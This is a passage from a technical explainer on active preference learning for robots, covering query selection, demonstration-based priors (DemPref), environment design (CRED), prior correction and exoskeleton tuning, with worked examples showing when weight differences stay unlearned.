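where the variance is taken over the posterior. This favours large feature differences in directions where the weights are still uncertain, much as postchoice symmetry does. But if every available pair has the form (a, a, b), the variance of w·ψ does not include w₁ − w₂. The gain from every question then falls towards zero while w₁ − w₂ remains unknown. A robot that stops when its questions are no longer worth their cost would stop here, so stopping shows only that the available questions have run out of information.

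The gain also depends on how much each feature varies. A feature that varies a tenth as much as another provides about a hundredth as much information per question, if its weight is equally uncertain. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues scaled their features to have equal variance under random actions, which reduces this imbalance.

Regret would also favour the third question, but only if each of its trajectories is best for a different passenger. If another trajectory offers so much clearance and smoothness that both passengers like it best, the regret is zero, and w₁ − w₂ stays unknown even though the available questions could have revealed it.

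### Favouring differences in one feature

A robot can make individual weights easier to learn by favouring pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Bıyık and colleagues gave such pairs a lower cost in their 2019 tests of when to stop asking:

c(Q) = ε − |ψᵢ*| + max |ψⱼ| over all j ≠ i*,

where i* is the feature with the largest absolute difference. The robot then maximises information gain minus cost. For ψ = (0.3, 0.2, 2), the cost is ε − 2 + 0.3 = ε − 1.7. For (3, 3, −4) it is ε − 1, and for (3, 3, 0) it is ε, because neither of the first two features stands out.

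The cost only reorders the available pairs. If clearance and smoothness always change together in those pairs, it leads the car to ask about speed, and w₁ − w₂ stays unknown.

The formula also mixes units, subtracting feature differences from bits. A two-option question can provide at most one bit, so a discount of 1.7 outweighs any possible difference in information. To balance the two, a designer would have to add a scaling factor.

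Asking only about single features would be a mistake, because an error-free answer to a query such as ψ = (2, 0, 0) reveals only whether w₁ is positive. Three such queries, one per feature, narrow the weights to an eighth of the sphere, and repeating them adds nothing. To learn how much speed is worth in units of clearance, the car has to ask about options that trade one for the other. Under the logistic model, the person's error rate gives some information about the size of a weight, but only if the model describes their errors correctly.

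Bıyık and colleagues introduced the cost because one-feature differences may be easier to interpret, and cited earlier research suggesting they may also speed up learning. They tested it on simulated people and measured when the robot stopped, so their results don't show either benefit.

### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations can give the robot information about the weights before it asks anything. DemPref, the method that Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns them into a prior:

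p(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β w·S) p(w),

where S is the sum of the demonstrations' feature vectors and β sets how much the robot trusts them. The prior gives more probability to weights that would score the demonstrated behaviour highly. The robot then asks comparison questions as usual.

This formula depends only on S, so any number of demonstrations tilts the prior in a single direction. It can also create a false preference between features that always change together. Suppose that on the passenger's road, clearance is always two units higher than smoothness. Any demonstration then favours (0.8, 0, 0.6) over (0, 0.8, 0.6), by odds of 1.03 to 1 if β = 0.02 and 1.38 to 1 if β = 0.2, the two values used in the published simulations. This happens because DemPref's formula leaves out the sum over all the trajectories that the person could have chosen. The full probability of a demonstration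 divides by that sum, which would cancel the constant two-unit difference.

In the 2020 journal version, Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, since the robot doesn't choose its content. But the robot can tailor its questions to what the demonstration left uncertain. They prove that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse.

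The proof works for one question, because the best question after the demonstration is at least as informative as any question chosen earlier. For a longer series, the proof assumes that greedily chosen questions are together at least as informative as the series chosen without the demonstration. Choosing questions greedily by information gain does not guarantee this, as acknowledged in the same paper.

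Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order of demonstration and questions in four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task, 15 questions and one demonstration. Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but the difference was small. They used only one demonstration because adding more made the difference even smaller. Leaving out the demonstration had a much larger effect than changing the order, making alignment significantly worse, especially in the early questions. The simulated demonstration was the best trajectory in the pool, which a real person would rarely match.

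More demonstrations don't always help. In the simulated robot-arm task, the robot learned more slowly with three than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the task being hard to demonstrate well, since several poor demonstrations can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

In the user study with a real arm, a robot that learned from demonstrations alone in one setting gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle in several cases. In those cases, it didn't try to reach the goal when the obstacle was closer to it in a test than in training. The training setting had probably not shown how to weigh progress towards the goal against the risk of passing near the obstacle. The robot had this problem much less when it also learned from questions.

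Palan and colleagues also tried a method they call iterated correction, which keeps the demonstration as one of the options in each question and replaces it whenever the person prefers another option. At least one option then resembles behaviour the person wants, so the feature differences involve realistic alternatives. With a poor initial demonstration, ten of these questions did as well as about 20 ordinary ones in the spacecraft task and far more than 25 in the driving task. With a good one, ten did as well as about 15 in the spacecraft task and 20 in the driving task.

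### Changing the surroundings

CRED addresses the limited span by changing the scene to allow new feature differences. On the passenger's road, it might add a slow car in the next lane, so that the only way to keep more clearance is to brake hard. That would make a question like (3, −3, 0) possible.

The algorithm's outer loop searches for the scene whose best pair of trajectories is most informative. For each scene it tries, an inner loop plans the best trajectory for each of a diverse set of sampled weights and finds the pair with the largest information gain. Because evaluating a scene takes a lot of planning, the outer loop uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the gain for untried scenes and tests those where the predicted gain is high or uncertain.

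*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tested the first version with ten simulated users in two route-planning tasks, one in grid worlds with brick, gravel, sand and grass, and the other on street maps. The robot learned in one setting and then planned in others. The table gives the average reward it lost in the new settings compared with the best possible plan.

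| How the trajectories were generated | Scene chosen by the algorithm | Loss in new grid worlds | Loss on new street maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Best for the average weights, with some random actions | No | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Best for the average weights, with some random actions | Yes | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Best for varied weights | No | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Best for varied weights (CRED) | Yes | 0.70% | 0.01% |

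Changing the scene and planning for varied weights together reduced the loss sharply, but neither beat random trajectories by itself. A new scene helps only if the robot also generates trajectories that use the new possibilities. The improvement was statistically significant in the grid worlds but not on the street maps, where the losses were already small. Random trajectories did well partly because they didn't have to reach the goal, which gave them a wider range of features.

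In 2026, Tung and colleagues tested CRED on landing a spacecraft in different winds, carrying coffee across a table with movable objects, and choosing delivery routes over different terrain. They measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values, a demanding test because the grid includes combinations that may never occur in the training scene. CRED reached correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 in the three tasks. A method that planned for the average weights in a fixed scene levelled off at around 0.6 and stopped finding informative questions after about eight rounds. Choosing scenes at random usually gave worse results than searching for them, although random trajectories in random scenes did well in the delivery task.

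The 25 people in the user study each answered six questions per method in two of the tasks. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the learned weights could be compared with true ones.

| Method | Median correlation, table | Median correlation, delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
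| Best for the average weights, fixed scene | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were significant except the one over random trajectories in the table task.

The correlation can be high even when the robot hasn't learned some of the weights. Before scaling, the true weights in the delivery task were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 for each of the other two surfaces. If all five features varied equally over the grid, an estimate that included only asphalt would have a correlation of 0.91, so a high correlation is little evidence that the robot has learned the two smallest weights.

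CRED also assumes that people use the same weights in every scene. Suppose someone would cross grass to avoid a busy road but not a quiet one. Their answers about an invented scene could mislead the robot about the real scene if the two differ in traffic. Fixing this requires adding a feature for traffic, because fixed weights on the existing features can't describe a preference that depends on traffic, whichever scenes are chosen.

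### Correcting what demonstrations taught badly

A starting belief from demonstrations can be confidently wrong about features that the person paid little attention to. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues proposed correcting it before the first question. Their method first sorts the features into three groups. It flags features as poorly taught based on how much they vary across the demonstrations, and asks a language model ten times whether each feature is relevant to the task. It then fits a normal distribution to the belief from the demonstrations and edits it:

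- **Well-taught features** keep their estimated weights and uncertainty.
- **Poorly taught features** get a flat prior, so the demonstrations no longer affect their weights.
- **Irrelevant features** get a prior centred on zero, which is tighter when more of the language model's ten votes say "irrelevant".

The robot still chooses questions by information gain. Its questions are usually about the poorly taught weights, because the flat prior makes those the most uncertain. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In the choice model, the answer then depends only on that feature.

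Merker and colleagues simulated two robot-arm tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and the demonstrations gave poor information about one or two of the relevant features. The baseline was standard information gain, starting from the uncorrected demonstrations. Compared with this baseline, the new prior improved the true reward of the robot's top-ranked trajectories by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one configuration of the utensil task.

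The new prior also did better than the old prior combined with questions chosen to be informative about the poorly taught weights, so directing the questions was not enough while the prior was still misleading. Tightening the prior on irrelevant features alone produced a smaller gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding the bad information.

In simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, asking people to focus on one feature raised the reward quickly, but the reward then declined. The answers made the robot more certain about that feature's weight but didn't show how to trade the feature off against the others. As the estimated weight grew, the limit ‖w‖ ≤ 1 forced the other weights to shrink. One-feature questions have the same problem, though in their case the trajectories restrict the comparison rather than the instructions.

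Twelve people then taught the simulated coffee robot under four conditions, with or without the new prior and with or without explanations. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks per condition. The new prior and the explanations each improved the reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both) and by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants didn't significantly prefer the conditions with explanations, and some disliked having to ignore the other features.

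The study gave the robot the correct diagnosis of which feature was poorly taught, but in the simulations the diagnosis was sometimes wrong. When the method flagged a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it reset a good estimate to zero, and the robot performed worse until the answers had replaced the lost information. Missing a poorly taught feature is probably more serious, because the estimate stays overconfident and the robot is unlikely to ask about that feature. The same applies if the language model rules out a feature that matters. Merker and colleagues leave updating the diagnosis during questioning to future work.

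A better prior can't add missing trajectories to the pool either. In another test, a robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The pool contained few trajectories that stayed clear of both, so questions about balancing the two were rare. But the direction of the blade varied widely, and the robot learned to point the knife away from the cat even from random questions.

### When the robot can't produce the pair it wants

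The methods so far assume that a trajectory's features are known before the robot shows it. This assumption fails for an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person walk. The exoskeleton can choose its control settings, but the outcomes the wearer cares about, such as effort, also depend on how their body responds. A query that seems informative when it is chosen may therefore end up comparing different outcomes from those expected once the wearer tries it.

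*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) describes a robot that learns two models at once. A forward model predicts the outcomes of each control setting for this person, and a reward model estimates which outcomes the person prefers. In each round, the person tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one. The robot measures the actual outcomes before updating, so the update uses the comparison the person actually made, even if it differs from the intended one.

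The robot chooses the next setting by considering which outcomes and answers might follow and how each would update both models. It picks the setting it expects to leave the least to learn from other comparisons near the boundary of the person's preferences. The robot may therefore try a setting because it improves the forward model and makes later questions more accurate.

Park and Collins simulated 30 users with eight outcomes each. Their method needed about 413 questions to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10 per cent. Information gain based on the forward model's best guess needed 563, and random settings needed 958. With the most outcomes tested, ordinary information gain did worse than random settings. At two minutes each, 413 questions would take almost 14 hours. For pairs that differed more clearly in reward, about 50 questions were enough.

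The simulated rewards were nonlinear, and a linear model never reached the 10 per cent threshold. Leaving out a relevant feature did much more damage than including an irrelevant one, because a missing feature can distort the weights of the others, while an extra one uses up some questions. If the car's designer left out smoothness in the three-feature example, the car would learn a clearance weight of 0.8 for both passengers, even though one of them doesn't care about clearance. No one has yet tried the method with people.

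### Checking a published weight vector

A reader who has a study's sampled weight vectors can check how well the study determined the weights by computing the samples' covariance matrix. The eigenvectors give the directions, and the eigenvalues give the posterior variance along each one. If a direction keeps nearly all of its prior variance, the study learned almost nothing about it. A uniform prior over d weights has a variance of 1/d in every direction if ‖w‖ = 1, and 1/(d + 2) if ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

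Separate error bars for each weight hide the correlations between weights. After the 30 answers in the three-feature example, w₁ and w₂ each have a standard deviation of 0.75, and their correlation is −0.78. The negative correlation means the answers determined w₁ + w₂ much better than either weight alone.

The spread along a direction can shrink even when no question tests that direction. In the same example with ‖w‖ = 1, the variance along w₁ − w₂ ends at 96 per cent of its prior value, which matches how little the car learned about it. With ‖w‖ ≤ 1, it ends at 53 per cent, although no question separated the two features. Once the answers have determined w₁ + w₂ and w₃, the limit on length rules out large values of w₁ − w₂.

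The span of the questions distinguishes these cases. A reader who has the ψ vectors can stack them as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the questions cover each direction. Rescaling the features to similar ranges first helps, because the singular values depend on the units. The questions (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1) have singular values of 2.18, 1.13 and 0, and the zero corresponds to w₁ − w₂, which these questions leave open. If the posterior is wide in a direction that the questions did cover, the person may have answered inconsistently or cared about a missing feature, as some participants in the 2018 batch study may have done.

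The same calculation applies to the trajectories the robot will choose between after training. If they differ along a direction its questions never covered, the choice will depend partly on the prior.
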